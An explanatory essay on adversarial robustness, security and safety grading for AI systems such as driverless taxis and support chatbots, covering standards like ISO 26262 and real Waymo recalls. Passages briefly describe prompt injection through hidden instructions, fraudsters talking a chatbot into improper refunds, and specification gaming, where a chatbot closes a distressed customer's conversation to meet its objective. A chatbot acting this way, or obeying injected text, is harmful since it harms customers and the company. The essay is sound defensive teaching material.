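# Adversarial robustness and security requirements for safety-critical AI, from self-driving vehicles to support chatbots

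## What robustness and security mean, and why stakes matter

An artificial intelligence system is robust if it keeps behaving acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. It is secure if attackers cannot misuse it, damage it or steal from it. Engineers have long demanded both qualities of aircraft, power stations and payment networks. Machine learning makes both harder to achieve, because a learned system's behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than from rules written for each situation. How much robustness and security a system needs depends on how much harm its failures could cause. A self-driving car that misjudges the distance to a cyclist can kill, so it needs more of both than a film recommender, whose mistakes waste a viewer's evening.

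### A driverless taxi and a support chatbot

A driverless taxi senses its surroundings with cameras, laser sensors (lidar) that measure distance by timing reflected pulses of light, and radar that uses radio waves to measure distance and speed. Perception software turns these signals into a list of objects, such as a cyclist or a red light. Planning software estimates where the objects will move and picks a path, and control software converts the path into steering and braking. Some developers combine several of these stages into a single learned model, but the stages still help in tracing a failure. If perception misses a cyclist, planning may pick a path that hits her, and control will steer the taxi along it.

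The other example is a company's customer-support chatbot that is built around a language model, a neural network trained to continue text. The company places standing instructions, such as its refund rules, before every conversation. Search software retrieves passages from company documents and adds them to the text. The model can also call tools, small programs that look up an order, pay a refund or change the email address on an account. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models that act through tools, lists other parts that a careful design needs: memory, limits on what each tool may do, logs, and a channel through which a person can approve an action or take over.

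*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates predictive AI from generative AI. Predictive systems, such as the taxi's perception software, assign labels or estimates to an input, while generative systems, such as the chatbot, produce new material. The two kinds fail differently, but both usually use neural networks.

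### How a neural network can be wrong and confident

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A camera image enters as a grid of brightness values. Each layer of the network multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple operation, such as replacing negative results with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. A network that sorts images into categories outputs one score per category. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's outputs with known correct answers and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

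Developers then have to estimate how the network will do on new data. They usually split their data at random into three parts, one for fitting the weights, one for choosing settings and one, the test data, for estimating the error (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023, *Beyond generalization*). The estimate holds only if the data in actual use resemble the data already collected. Freiesleben and Grote cite a model that diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays partly by using irrelevant details, such as hooks at the edges of the images. A random split cannot expose such a shortcut, because the hooks appear in the test images too.

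The network's stated confidence offers less protection than one might hope. A classifier usually converts its scores z into percentages with the formula

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / (exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))),

where K is the number of categories. Take a sign reader with only two categories, "stop" and "speed limit", and suppose that an image yields scores of 8 and 2. The formula gives "stop" a share of 1/(1 + exp(−6)), or about 99.75%. But the shares always add up to 100%, whatever the image shows. A picture of a pizza advertisement also gets divided between the two signs, quite possibly 99 to 1. In the simplest such network, with one layer and no constant terms, doubling every brightness value doubles both scores. The gap grows from 6 to 12 and the confidence rises to 99.9994%, even though the image may now look like nothing in the training data.

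Attackers can produce the same effect on purpose. Freiesleben and Grote mention a case in which researchers added noise to medical images that no human could see, and the model then classified moles as malignant tumours with high confidence. A language model uses the same formula to choose the next fragment of text. The percentage then reflects how well a continuation fits the patterns the model learned in training, so a refund policy that does not exist can get a high percentage.

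### Telling the terms apart

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, follows an international standard in defining a robust system as one that maintains its performance under many different conditions. A self-driving taxi that still detects pedestrians in heavy rain is robust in this sense. Adversarial robustness is robustness against changes chosen by someone who wants the system to fail. The standard case is an adversarial example, an altered input that makes a model give a wrong output. Vassilev and colleagues list altered images that led models to read stop signs as speed limit signs.

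Security is broader than robustness. It means protecting a system, its data and its functions against deliberate interference. If a thief logs in with a stolen staff password and raises a chatbot's refund limit, the company has a security failure, even though nobody has fooled the model and every answer it gives follows its instructions.

Guarding against accidents takes different tools from guarding against attacks. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, explain why with the example of Alice sending Bob a message. To catch random noise on the line, Alice attaches a checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the message, and Bob recomputes it to see if it matches. Noise will hardly ever corrupt the message and the checksum in a way that leaves them matching, but Eve, an intelligent adversary, can rewrite the message and attach a new checksum. To detect her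 changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Likewise, testing a self-driving taxi on ten thousand randomly chosen rainy scenes shows a good deal about how it copes with rain, but little about how it would fare against a person searching for the one scene that defeats it.

Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people, property or the environment. Lin and colleagues use "AI safety" only for unintended harm and "AI security" for deliberate attacks, though they note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use under safety. Their narrower usage helps engineers choose tools, while the broader definition covers an injury whatever its cause. Lin and colleagues' examples show that a system can have one without the other. A vehicle can be safe in normal conditions but open to remote hacking, and a medical system can keep out every intruder but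 still harm patients through built-in bias. A security breach can also become a safety failure, as when an attacker hijacks a vehicle and it crashes.

A robust system can be unsafe. Suppose a developer trains the chatbot to close conversations quickly. It may do so reliably in any language, despite any number of spelling mistakes, and still close the conversation of a customer who has just written that he wants to die. Making the chatbot more robust would only make this wrong behaviour more reliable. Qi and colleagues call this specification gaming, in which a system meets its literal objective but violates the intention behind it.

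A safe system can also lack robustness. A taxi that pulls over whenever rain blurs its cameras can't operate in a shower, but it harms nobody, at least on a street with somewhere to stop. This is broadly consistent with Qi and colleagues' view that robustness is often necessary for safety, because the taxi can stop safely only if it can still detect the blur and reach the kerb in the rain. Its fallback, the thing it does when it can no longer do its task, must therefore be robust even where its ordinary driving is not.

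Resilience is the ability to limit harm and recover after a failure or a successful attack. Suppose a fraudster persuades the chatbot to issue forty improper refunds. A daily limit blocks the forty-first, staff switch off the refund tool and reverse the payments, and the service is back by evening. The chatbot was not robust to the fraudster, but the company's system as a whole was resilient. NIST treats resilience as one part of security, alongside measures to avoid and repel attacks. Resilience also applies to failures that don't involve an attack, such as a taxi's burst tyre.

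### Robustness of what, to what, and within what tolerance

The claim "this taxi is robust" has to be more specific before anyone can check it. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that general definitions, including those behind the EU's AI Act, leave developers to guess what they must demonstrate. They ask developers to state which aspect of performance must stay stable ("robustness of what"), which changes it must withstand ("robustness to what"), and the environment the system operates in. A tolerance then sets how far performance may drop.

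Tamponi and colleagues build on Freiesleben and Grote, who put the idea in mathematical form. Call the thing that must stay stable the target, T, and the thing that changes the modifier, M. Let D be the set of changes that count and α the tolerance. The target is robust if

d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D.

Here d measures how far the target has moved, and do(M = m) means that someone sets the modifier to m. Setting it matters because recorded journeys in the rain may also differ from dry ones in season and traffic, so simply comparing records would not isolate the effect of the rain.

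The words "for every" make the claim false if a taxi copes with only 999 of the 1,000 lighting conditions in D. The developer can fix the failure, or can shrink D and keep the taxi off the road in that light. Success within D is not evidence about changes outside it. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, stress that evidence about one type of change does not establish robustness to another. In their example, a claim about an image classifier specifies the type of noise, its severity and the minimum accuracy the classifier must keep. Blur, fog and altered lighting need separate tests.

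That minimum accuracy is needed because the formula only measures how much a system's performance changes between conditions. A detector that misses three in ten pedestrians both on a clear day and in fog would pass, because its performance has not changed. Tamponi and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that developers have already established the system's performance under standard conditions. Where lives depend on the result, it is better to include the minimum in the claim.

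Specifying what must be robust means deciding which errors matter most. Tamponi and colleagues contrast two measures. Precision is the share of the items a system selects that are correct. Recall is the share of the items it should select that it does select. A filter that picks out videos suitable for children needs high precision, since showing a harmful video is worse than losing some harmless ones. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may prefer recall and accept false alarms. The taxi needs very high recall for pedestrians, but false alarms are also dangerous, because a car that brakes hard for shadows risks being hit from behind. The chatbot needs precision when it approves refunds and recall when it looks for customers in distress.

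Even for systems that look alike, robustness can mean withstanding different things. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. One group tested a kidney cancer classifier with six kinds of attack, each at three strengths. The other trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and checked whether it still worked on American ones. Tamponi and colleagues count both as tests of robustness, but neither set of results could replace the other. The Shenzhen study tested the effect of distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, gives a similar example of a model trained on patients from a few hospitals and then used in many.

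For the taxi and the chatbot, a first specification might look like this:

| | Driverless taxi | Support chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Of what | Detecting people in time to stop; reaching a safe stop after a fault | Stating the company's real policy; acting on an account only for its owner; passing people in distress to a human |
| To what, by accident | Rain, low sun, a dirty lens, a dead sensor | Misspellings, mixed languages, outdated documents, a tool that returns an error |
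| To what, by attack | Altered signs, false sensor signals | Impersonation, instructions hidden in an email or document |
| Operating environment | Approved streets, speeds and weather | The company's chat window, with a fixed list of tools |
| Tolerance | Almost no loss in detecting people; large losses in punctuality | Some loss of speed and polish; almost no loss in checking who may act on an account |

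Each column holds several claims with very different tolerances, which is why a single robustness score for a whole product means little.

The chatbot's column is also harder to turn into tests. Researchers can measure how much an image's brightness values change. For text, some count how many words they can replace before a classifier's answer changes, but a customer who adds only the word "not" may well need a different answer. For the most dangerous functions, it is simpler to specify the allowed action, such as requiring the refund tool to pay only the account's owner regardless of the text.

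### Protection in proportion to risk

The appropriate tolerance depends on the stakes, meaning how severe, widespread and irreversible the harm from a failure would be. Freiesleben and Grote allow a model that supports clinical decisions much less tolerance than one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers. The same idea appears as a general principle in *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission. One of the guidelines' seven requirements is technical robustness and safety, under which systems should be resilient, secure, accurate and reliable, with a fallback plan in case something goes wrong. The level of safety measures depends on the magnitude of the risk, which in turn depends on what the system is capable of doing. NIST similarly calls for the most thorough process when there is a risk of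 serious injury or death.

The more harm an error can do, the rarer it has to be. Suppose a chatbot handles a million conversations a month and gets one in 10,000 badly wrong. If it only quotes opening hours, a hundred people a month find a closed door, but if it can change the email address on an account, a hundred people may lose their accounts to strangers. If the second kind of error is a thousand times as harmful, the failure rate would have to fall to one in ten million just to keep the expected harm the same. Even that rate is too high where the harm is irreversible, such as a death, because later gains can't make up for it.

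Protecting every system to the highest level would have drawbacks. Freiesleben and Grote report that defences against adversarial examples may reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Strict security can also make a system too inconvenient to use, as it would if a chatbot required identification before giving opening hours.

The principle gives a general direction but doesn't set a numerical requirement. Vassilev and colleagues measure risk by the degree of threat and the severity of the outcome, but they decline to recommend how much risk to accept because they say it depends on the application. Older safety-critical industries use formal grades to decide this.

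The stakes can also change after launch. Qi and colleagues observe that an injected instruction that produces only misleading text in a plain chat can trigger unauthorised, even irreversible, actions once the model has tools. Letting a support chatbot issue refunds can therefore make the previously accepted failure rate too high, even if the model itself is unchanged. Even without tools, a chatbot becomes a high-stakes system when a suicidal customer writes to it.

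## How stakes are turned into a required level

Engineers in older safety-critical industries grade each function of a system by what could happen if it failed. The grade, called an integrity level, determines how rigorously developers must build and check that function. The grade applies to a function rather than a whole product, so a taxi's pedestrian detection can have a strict grade while its passenger news screen has none.

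### Rating a hazard on the road

Carmakers use ISO 26262, an international standard on faults in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. An analyst lists the ways in which a function could malfunction and combines each with a situation the vehicle might be in at the time, such as driving past a school. The analyst then rates each combination on three scales. Severity is how badly people could get hurt. Exposure is how likely the vehicle is to be in that situation, which has nothing to do with how often the part fails. Controllability is how easily the driver, or anyone else involved, could still prevent the harm. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, applied these classes in a 2018 study of systems that steer a car to keep it in its lane:

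| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
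| 4 | – | High probability | – |

ISO 26262 contains a grid for looking up a hazard's grade, called its automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) reduces the grid to a sum of the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives D, the strictest grade; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the total is lower, or any of the three numbers is zero, the hazard gets no grade and ordinary quality management (QM) is enough. If a hazard can arise in several situations, the worst one determines its grade.

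Suppose a taxi is approaching a pedestrian crossing at 50 km/h when the computer running its pedestrian detection fails. A woman is on the crossing, and the taxi doesn't brake. She may well die, so severity is S3. NHTSA's analysts rated exposure as E4 for situations that take up more than a tenth of a vehicle's operating time, and a city taxi probably spends more than that on streets where people cross.

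Controllability depends on whether someone can prevent the collision. In an ordinary car that uses the same detection system as an aid, an attentive driver would see the woman and brake. If the analyst considers that simple, the rating is C1 and the sum is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, which is grade B. If the analyst thinks it takes more skill, the rating is C2 and the grade is C. In the driverless taxi, nobody can brake and the woman can't be relied on to jump clear. The rating is therefore C3, and the sum rises to 10, which is grade D, even though the computer and the street are the same.

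NHTSA's results follow this pattern. Steering too little, so that the car drifts out of its lane, was rated B with an attentive driver. It was rated D with no driver, or with a driver who was supposed to supervise but had stopped paying attention. The analysts cited a finding that a distracted driver takes about 0.7 seconds to start steering after a warning, and other studies in which drivers took around ten seconds to return their attention to the road. Steering too much was rated D even with an attentive driver, presumably because a sudden swerve leaves too little time to react.

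The higher grade also extends to other parts of the vehicle. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) points out that an automated driving system relies on components from an existing car, which must then meet stricter requirements than they were designed for. Engineers have to analyse these components again, which raises costs.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving a driverless vehicle credit for what it can do in the driver's place by rating its fallback. The rating measures transferability, the ability to hand control from the main driving system to a backup and reach a safe state before a fault can do harm. Its classes run from T0, a seamless handover, to T3, no workable fallback. Developers would have to report the conditions, the type of fault and the number of trials, and base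 the class on a cautious lower estimate of the success rate.

Shinde and colleagues also compare the class claimed for a design with the class that tests support. Suppose engineers design a taxi to pull over after a fault and claim T1. On a street where parked cars block the kerb, it can only stop in its lane, which is T2. Because of this one-class gap, the developer must qualify the claim, gather more evidence or keep the taxi off such streets. The comparison is a useful check on the fallback, but letting a good fallback lower the hazard's grade would be risky, because developers could then build the fallback less rigorously even though the woman on the crossing depends on it.

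A function can be rated below D even when the vehicle has no driver. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) gives the ratings for a driverless vehicle that follows roadworks crews along the hard shoulder of German motorways. Detecting people and other obstacles in its path got only QM, because the vehicle travels at no more than 12 km/h and people can generally get out of its way.

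Their analysis also shows how a design change can move a strict requirement to a different part of the system. At first, the vehicle's sensors, software and steering all needed a high grade because the vehicle could steer across the shoulder marking into traffic. The team then limited the steering angle, so that a mistaken command would make the vehicle drift into the lane slowly enough for other drivers to react. The D grade moved to this limit, and the requirement to stay behind the marking fell to B. The limit is far easier to verify than a system that interprets camera images.

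### Target failure rates

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety functions in industry. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, each with a range of permitted failure rates. Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a university course text, that the measure depends on how often a function has to act. For a function that acts continuously, or at least once a year, engineers count dangerous failures per hour. For one that acts less often, such as an emergency valve, they use the probability that it fails when needed. If an accident would happen every year without the valve, a SIL 2 valve that fails once in 200 demands reduces that to once every 200 years.

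Aviation starts from the effect of a failure on the aircraft and the people in it. Under *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on the systems of large aircraft, a failure that would kill two or more people is catastrophic, and its average probability must be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. As the International Federation of Airworthiness explains, if all of an aircraft's systems together may cause one accident in ten million hours, and about a hundred different failures could each cause one, then each failure is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion hours.

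IEC 62304, a standard for medical device software, defines three classes without assigning failure rates to them. Class C is for software that could contribute to death or serious injury, class B for lesser injuries, and class A for software that creates no unacceptable risk. The analyst considers protections outside the software before choosing the class.

The table gives the upper limits. Microchip's *Rationale*, a chip maker's documentation, is the source for the car grades.

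| Scheme | Grade | Dangerous failures allowed per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, general industry | SIL 1 | 10,000 |
| | SIL 2 | 1,000 |
| | SIL 3 | 100 |
| | SIL 4 | 10 |
| ISO 26262, road vehicles | ASIL B and C | 100 |
| | ASIL D | 10 |
| Aviation | Major | 10,000 |
| | Hazardous | 100 |
| | Catastrophic | 1 |
| IEC 62304, medical software | Classes A to C | No rate |

These equivalences are rough. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* notes that a SIL reflects only the probability of failure, whereas an ASIL reflects severity, exposure and controllability. Lundteigen reports that some industries exclude SIL 4, the strictest grade, because they consider it unrealistic to build and operate a function that meets it, although many railway signalling functions do.

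The reason for such strict rates is clearer when they are multiplied across a fleet. If 10,000 taxis each drive ten hours a day, the fleet drives 36.5 million hours a year. At the SIL 1 limit, a single safety function would fail dangerously 365 times a year across the fleet, and at the ASIL D limit about once every three years. The FAA also considers the whole fleet when it defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one that nobody expects to occur in the entire operating life of all aircraft of the type.

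### Why software has no failure rate of this kind

The hourly rates describe hardware that fails at random. A circuit ages, overheats or cracks, and with enough identical circuits an engineer can estimate how many will fail in a million hours. Software doesn't wear out, but if a line of code mishandles a date, it will do so every time that date comes up, in every copy. Lundteigen calls such flaws systematic faults, and warns that reliability calculations can't always include them.

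For software, the grade therefore mainly determines how much work goes into preventing and finding mistakes. The software, the tools and the procedures people follow must meet more and stricter requirements for a SIL 3 function than for a SIL 1 function. In aviation, developers of complex systems must show that their requirements are complete and correct, that the design meets them and that a fault in one part can't spread. The FAA expects this because nobody can test every state of such a system. The work must be more rigorous when a possible failure is more severe.

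In *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, Van Eikema Hommes (2016) compared how standards grade software. DO-178C, the aviation industry's software guidance, grades software by severity alone and doesn't accept calculated software failure rates. MIL-STD-882E, the US military's safety standard, combines severity with how much control the software has and how independently it acts. Under ISO 26262, software inherits the hazard's grade, sometimes at a reduced level. According to Van Eikema Hommes, most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, so the code may be working as specified.

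A trained neural network has the same property. If its weights stay fixed, the same image will normally produce the same mistake in every taxi in the fleet. Developers can measure how many pedestrians it misses in a set of scenes, but that figure depends on the scenes. An ASIL D label on a perception computer therefore doesn't mean that the network overlooks a pedestrian only once in a hundred million hours, and establishing the actual rate is a separate and much harder task.

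### When nothing is broken

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so the crossing example assumed a computer failure. But a taxi whose components all work can still miss the woman, because low sun washes out the image or because the network's training data included nobody in such a costume. For this reason, NHTSA excluded perception failures and poor lighting from its lane-keeping study and called for a separate analysis.

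That analysis is the subject of ISO 21448, a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards from a function that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. Developers look for the conditions that trigger such hazards, improve the system or restrict where it drives, and then search for hazardous situations they hadn't thought of. They also have to decide in advance how much remaining risk is acceptable. Severity and controllability still matter, but repairing a part won't help, and neither will adding a second identical one, because sun glare that affects one camera also affects another of the same type.

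ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts the approaches of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to vehicle components whose behaviour is learned from data. It treats gaps in the training data as a possible cause of harm that developers must look for and control, much as they would a bug or a defective chip.

A strict grade for such a component has to be split into separate requirements. Researchers at Stanford tested more than 500 image models on five measures, including accuracy on slightly unfamiliar images, the ability to recognise wholly unfamiliar ones, and resistance to tampering. Almost every change to the training improved only one measure, according to CSET, the Georgetown University policy centre that funded the work. A notable exception was starting from a model already trained on other data.

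### One chatbot, four required levels

Support chatbots have no comparable grading standard in common use, but the same reasoning applies. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning products, argues that developers outside the traditional safety-critical fields pay too little attention to harm, since software that is unlikely to kill anyone can still cause stress or contribute to mental health problems. It recommends ranking hazards by rough categories of likelihood and severity. The basic protections it lists include ways to undo an action or appeal a decision.

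The following table rates four versions of one company's chatbot. The ratings are an illustration, not a standard. They depend on the severity of the harm, whether someone can reverse it, how much authority the chatbot has to act, and how many people a fault could affect.

| Version | Severity | Reversibility | Authority | Number of users | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from help pages | Wasted time, minor annoyance | Easy: the customer checks the page or asks again | None | Nearly all customers | Basic |
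| States terms a customer relies on | Loss of money, a missed deadline | Usually possible, if the company honours what the chatbot promised | Informal: customers treat its word as the company's | Customers about to buy, cancel or claim | Moderate |
| Resets accounts | Theft, exposure of private data | Partial: the company can restore an account but can't make data secret again | High: it acts directly | Customers who are locked out, but any account is a possible target | High |
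| People in crisis use it | Serious injury or death | None | None over accounts, but its words may influence a decision | Few, and the company doesn't know who they are | Highest |

The worst consequence in each row determines its level. Adding up the columns, as ISO 26262 does with its three scales, would rate the crisis version too low, because its few users in crisis and its lack of power to act would offset the high rating for a possible death. Grading by authority alone, a tempting rule for software agents, would give the crisis version the same level as the help-page version. Authority matters most for the account version, which can give a customer's account to a stranger even when there is nothing wrong with the text it writes.

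As with vehicles, the strict requirements apply to particular functions. In the crisis version of the chatbot, recognising distress and passing the person to a human need the highest level, while the tone of a delivery update doesn't.

The company can also lower the stakes, as the German team did with its steering limit. If a reset takes effect only after 24 hours, and a message to the owner's old address includes a cancel button, the owner can stop many wrong resets in time. The delay inconveniences honest customers, but it is easier to build and test than a model that no impostor can fool, even with repeated attempts.

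Unlike the others, the crisis version can arise without anyone deciding to build it, because any public chatbot may receive a message from a suicidal customer. Developers of public chatbots should therefore at least plan for such a message.

### What scale does to a small rate

Suppose a chatbot seriously harms someone in one conversation in a million. That sounds safe, and for any single customer it may be. At ten million conversations a day, the expected number of harms is

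10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 a day,

or 3,650 a year. If the harms are independent of one another, the chance of getting through a day without any is e^(−10), about one in 22,000. To bring the total down to one a year, the rate would have to fall to one in 3.65 billion conversations. A small shop with 1,000 conversations a day and the same chatbot would expect one harm in a little under three years.

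The rate also looks less impressive next to the industrial targets. If conversations average six minutes, ten million of them take a million hours. Ten harms in a million hours equals 10,000 in a billion hours, which is the limit for SIL 1, the least strict level in IEC 61508.

There are good reasons to demand more of the large service than of the shop, even though a customer of either runs the same risk per conversation and, one could argue, deserves the same protection. An improvement that costs a million dollars prevents thousands of harms at the large service and hardly any at the shop. Systematic faults also repeat in every copy, so a bad update can reach millions of people before anyone notices. It would be odd if a company could escape strict requirements by splitting itself into a hundred smaller ones. But if a hundred companies use the same underlying model, the risk of a widespread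 fault is also a reason to demand more of the model's developer, however small each company is.

### The case for grading, and the objections

Grading directs limited effort to the functions whose failure would do the most harm, and these aren't always the obvious ones. Before the project began, experts on the German roadworks vehicle underestimated how much work its mode display would need. The analysis showed that if the display gave the wrong mode, the vehicle could enter the traffic lane and cause a severe accident, so the display was graded A. With a single standard for every function, the team would have either missed this risk or had to treat every indicator light as strictly as a brake.

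General-purpose models are harder to fit into such a scheme because their developers, unlike a carmaker designing a brake, can't know what the product will be used for. One customer might use a language model to write poems and another to advise on drug doses. Even for a slow vehicle confined to the hard shoulder, Stolte and colleagues needed several rounds to make their analysis consistent, and they warned that relying on expert knowledge alone could miss dangerous scenarios. A complete list of such scenarios isn't achievable for a model that can discuss anything.

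The usual approach is to grade the application instead of the model. Manufacturers already certify components under IEC 61508 for use in several sectors, and the company that builds the plant decides what level each function needs there. Likewise, a company that lets a chatbot reset accounts can grade that function and repeat the analysis whenever it adds a tool. This works well for risks that come from the chatbot's authority, which the company controls, but less well for risks that depend on who uses it. NHTSA dealt with a related problem by rating foreseeable misuse, such as drivers who stop watching the road, alongside proper use. A chatbot's developers can likewise rate foreseeable use by customers in crisis. But a model's developer still has to deal with dangers that can't be seen in any single application.

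Another objection is that grades can understate rare catastrophes. Van Eikema Hommes gives an example from ISO 26262 in which a driver leaves the motorway on a tightly curved exit ramp with adaptive cruise control on. The radar may not allow the system to slow the car safely, and the car may hit the vehicle ahead. Severity is S3, but exposure is only E2 because such ramps are rare, and the standard's examples suggest a controllability of C0 or C1 because the driver can brake. The sum is at most 6, so a potentially fatal hazard gets only QM. The worst-situation rule may still raise the final grade, but the low figures for exposure and controllability often rest on judgement, and Van Eikema Hommes cites psychological research showing that people are poor at predicting rare events. The severity scale also stops at S3, so it does not distinguish one death from fifty.

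These weaknesses are reasons to improve grading, not to abandon it. Where no valid statistics exist, Van Eikema Hommes regards severity alone as the most conservative basis for a grade, which in effect sets the probability of the bad situation at 100%. The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is calculated to be. Both rules suit irreversible harms. But grading every conceivable use of a general-purpose model by severity alone would put nearly all of them in the top grade, and the grades would no longer help set priorities. Severity alone is more useful for setting a minimum grade for specific functions, such as detecting pedestrians or responding to a suicidal customer.

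A serious objection to strict requirements is that they can lead to deaths. In a hypothetical city, human drivers kill 100 people a year. Driverless taxis would kill 80 a year if they replaced those drivers today, or 40 a year if they launched after two more years of development. Waiting would mean 40 more deaths over those two years. If an early launch kept the taxis at 80 deaths a year for good, waiting would make up for those deaths by the end of the third year and save 40 lives every year after that. But if developers could launch now and still make the same improvement in two years, waiting would have no such benefit. Similarly, a chatbot that turns away everyone in distress may leave someone without help who would have accepted a helpline number.

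The invented figures assume that the taxis would kill 80 people and not 130, but this is usually uncertain. Strict requirements are partly meant to settle the question before the public is exposed to the risk. The people at risk also include pedestrians who never chose to take part. A bad start can also delay the benefits for longer than careful preparation would. Lundteigen notes that one major accident can put a company out of business and lead to a ban on a whole sector.

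Giving the system an easier task is often better than waiting or lowering the standard. The German team wanted its vehicle to use the motorway's right-hand lane to drive around obstacles. That proved too difficult for the project's resources, so the team kept the vehicle mainly on the hard shoulder and at very low speed, where it could do useful work with far less demanding obstacle detection. A taxi company can begin on slow streets in good weather, and a company can have its support chatbot explain how to reset an account before letting it perform the reset. People outside the first service area still have to wait, so the objection to delay still holds for them. But developers can offer some of the benefit early without exposing anyone to a system that falls short of its required level.

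## Failures that need no attacker

An AI system can perform below its required level even when every component works and nobody is attacking it. Often the software behaves as it did in testing, but its inputs or surroundings have changed. The model usually gives no sign of the change, so the company may first hear of the problem from a customer or the police.

### Five ways to fail without warning

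Distribution shift, the mismatch between a model's training data and the data it meets in use, can raise the error rate without any change to the model. Suppose a taxi's perception software misses 0.1% of obstacles on ordinary roads and 20% at night-time roadworks. If one test scene in 1,000 shows such roadworks, the measured error is

0.999 × 0.1% + 0.001 × 20% ≈ 0.12%.

In a city with many repairs under way, one scene in 20 might show them. The same software then misses

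0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 1.1%,

or about nine times as many. The camera supplies an unfamiliar arrangement of cones and lamps, and the software returns an ordinary list of objects with a few missing. A missed object has no entry in the list, so there is no low confidence score to alert anyone.

A deteriorating sensor can cause similar trouble. A camera that a knock has turned by one degree is harder to notice than a dead one, because its picture stays sharp. A pedestrian 50 metres away then appears almost 90 centimetres to one side of her true position, perhaps on the kerb instead of in the road. The network may still be highly confident, because she looks like a normal pedestrian and the pixel values don't show which way the camera is pointing.

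Some failures happen only when several familiar conditions coincide. These conditions often share a cause, which makes the combination far more common than it would be if they were independent. A storm, for example, can bring darkness, standing water and dead traffic lights at once. If the three were independent and each occurred in one minute of driving in 1,000, all three would occur together in only one minute in a billion. Developers may have tested each condition separately, and each part of the software may work as designed, and so report no error, while the car as a whole does the wrong thing.

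A system can also lose a service it depends on. Suppose a support chatbot looks up an order while the database is down, and the lookup tool returns an empty list instead of an error message. The chatbot tells the customer she has no orders. The model would receive the same empty list if she really had none, so it has no basis for warning her that the lookup failed.

Drift is a gradual change in the world after launch. A company might shorten its refund period from 60 days to 30 but leave the old page among the documents its chatbot searches. Customers ask the same questions as before and get the same fluent answers, which are now wrong. The model's confidence doesn't fall, so the company will notice only if someone compares the answers with the current policy.

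### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, owns its taxis, so it can carry out a recall by updating their software or limiting where they drive. The table lists five of its recalls. The two November recalls each appear to cover the whole fleet. Their vehicle count comes from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), and the earlier counts come from Waymo's filings with NHTSA.

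| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on while a school bus still had its stop signals active | Software update, 5–17 November 2025 |
| 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for flood water on faster roads but didn't stop | Limits on where and when the cars drive, from 20 April; Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed |
| 2 July 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones at speed | Software update, 16–29 June 2026 |
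| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving while Waymo develops a remedy |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | Software update, completed 6 November 2026 |

The school bus fault came from two functions that interacted badly. As Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars already had features that kept them from blocking "priority vehicles" such as buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A car waiting for a school bus could now calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and later traced the first known case to 22 September. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, but no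 collisions.

On 22 September, a Waymo in Atlanta drove around the front of a stopped school bus, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency considered it likely that similar incidents had already happened, partly because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

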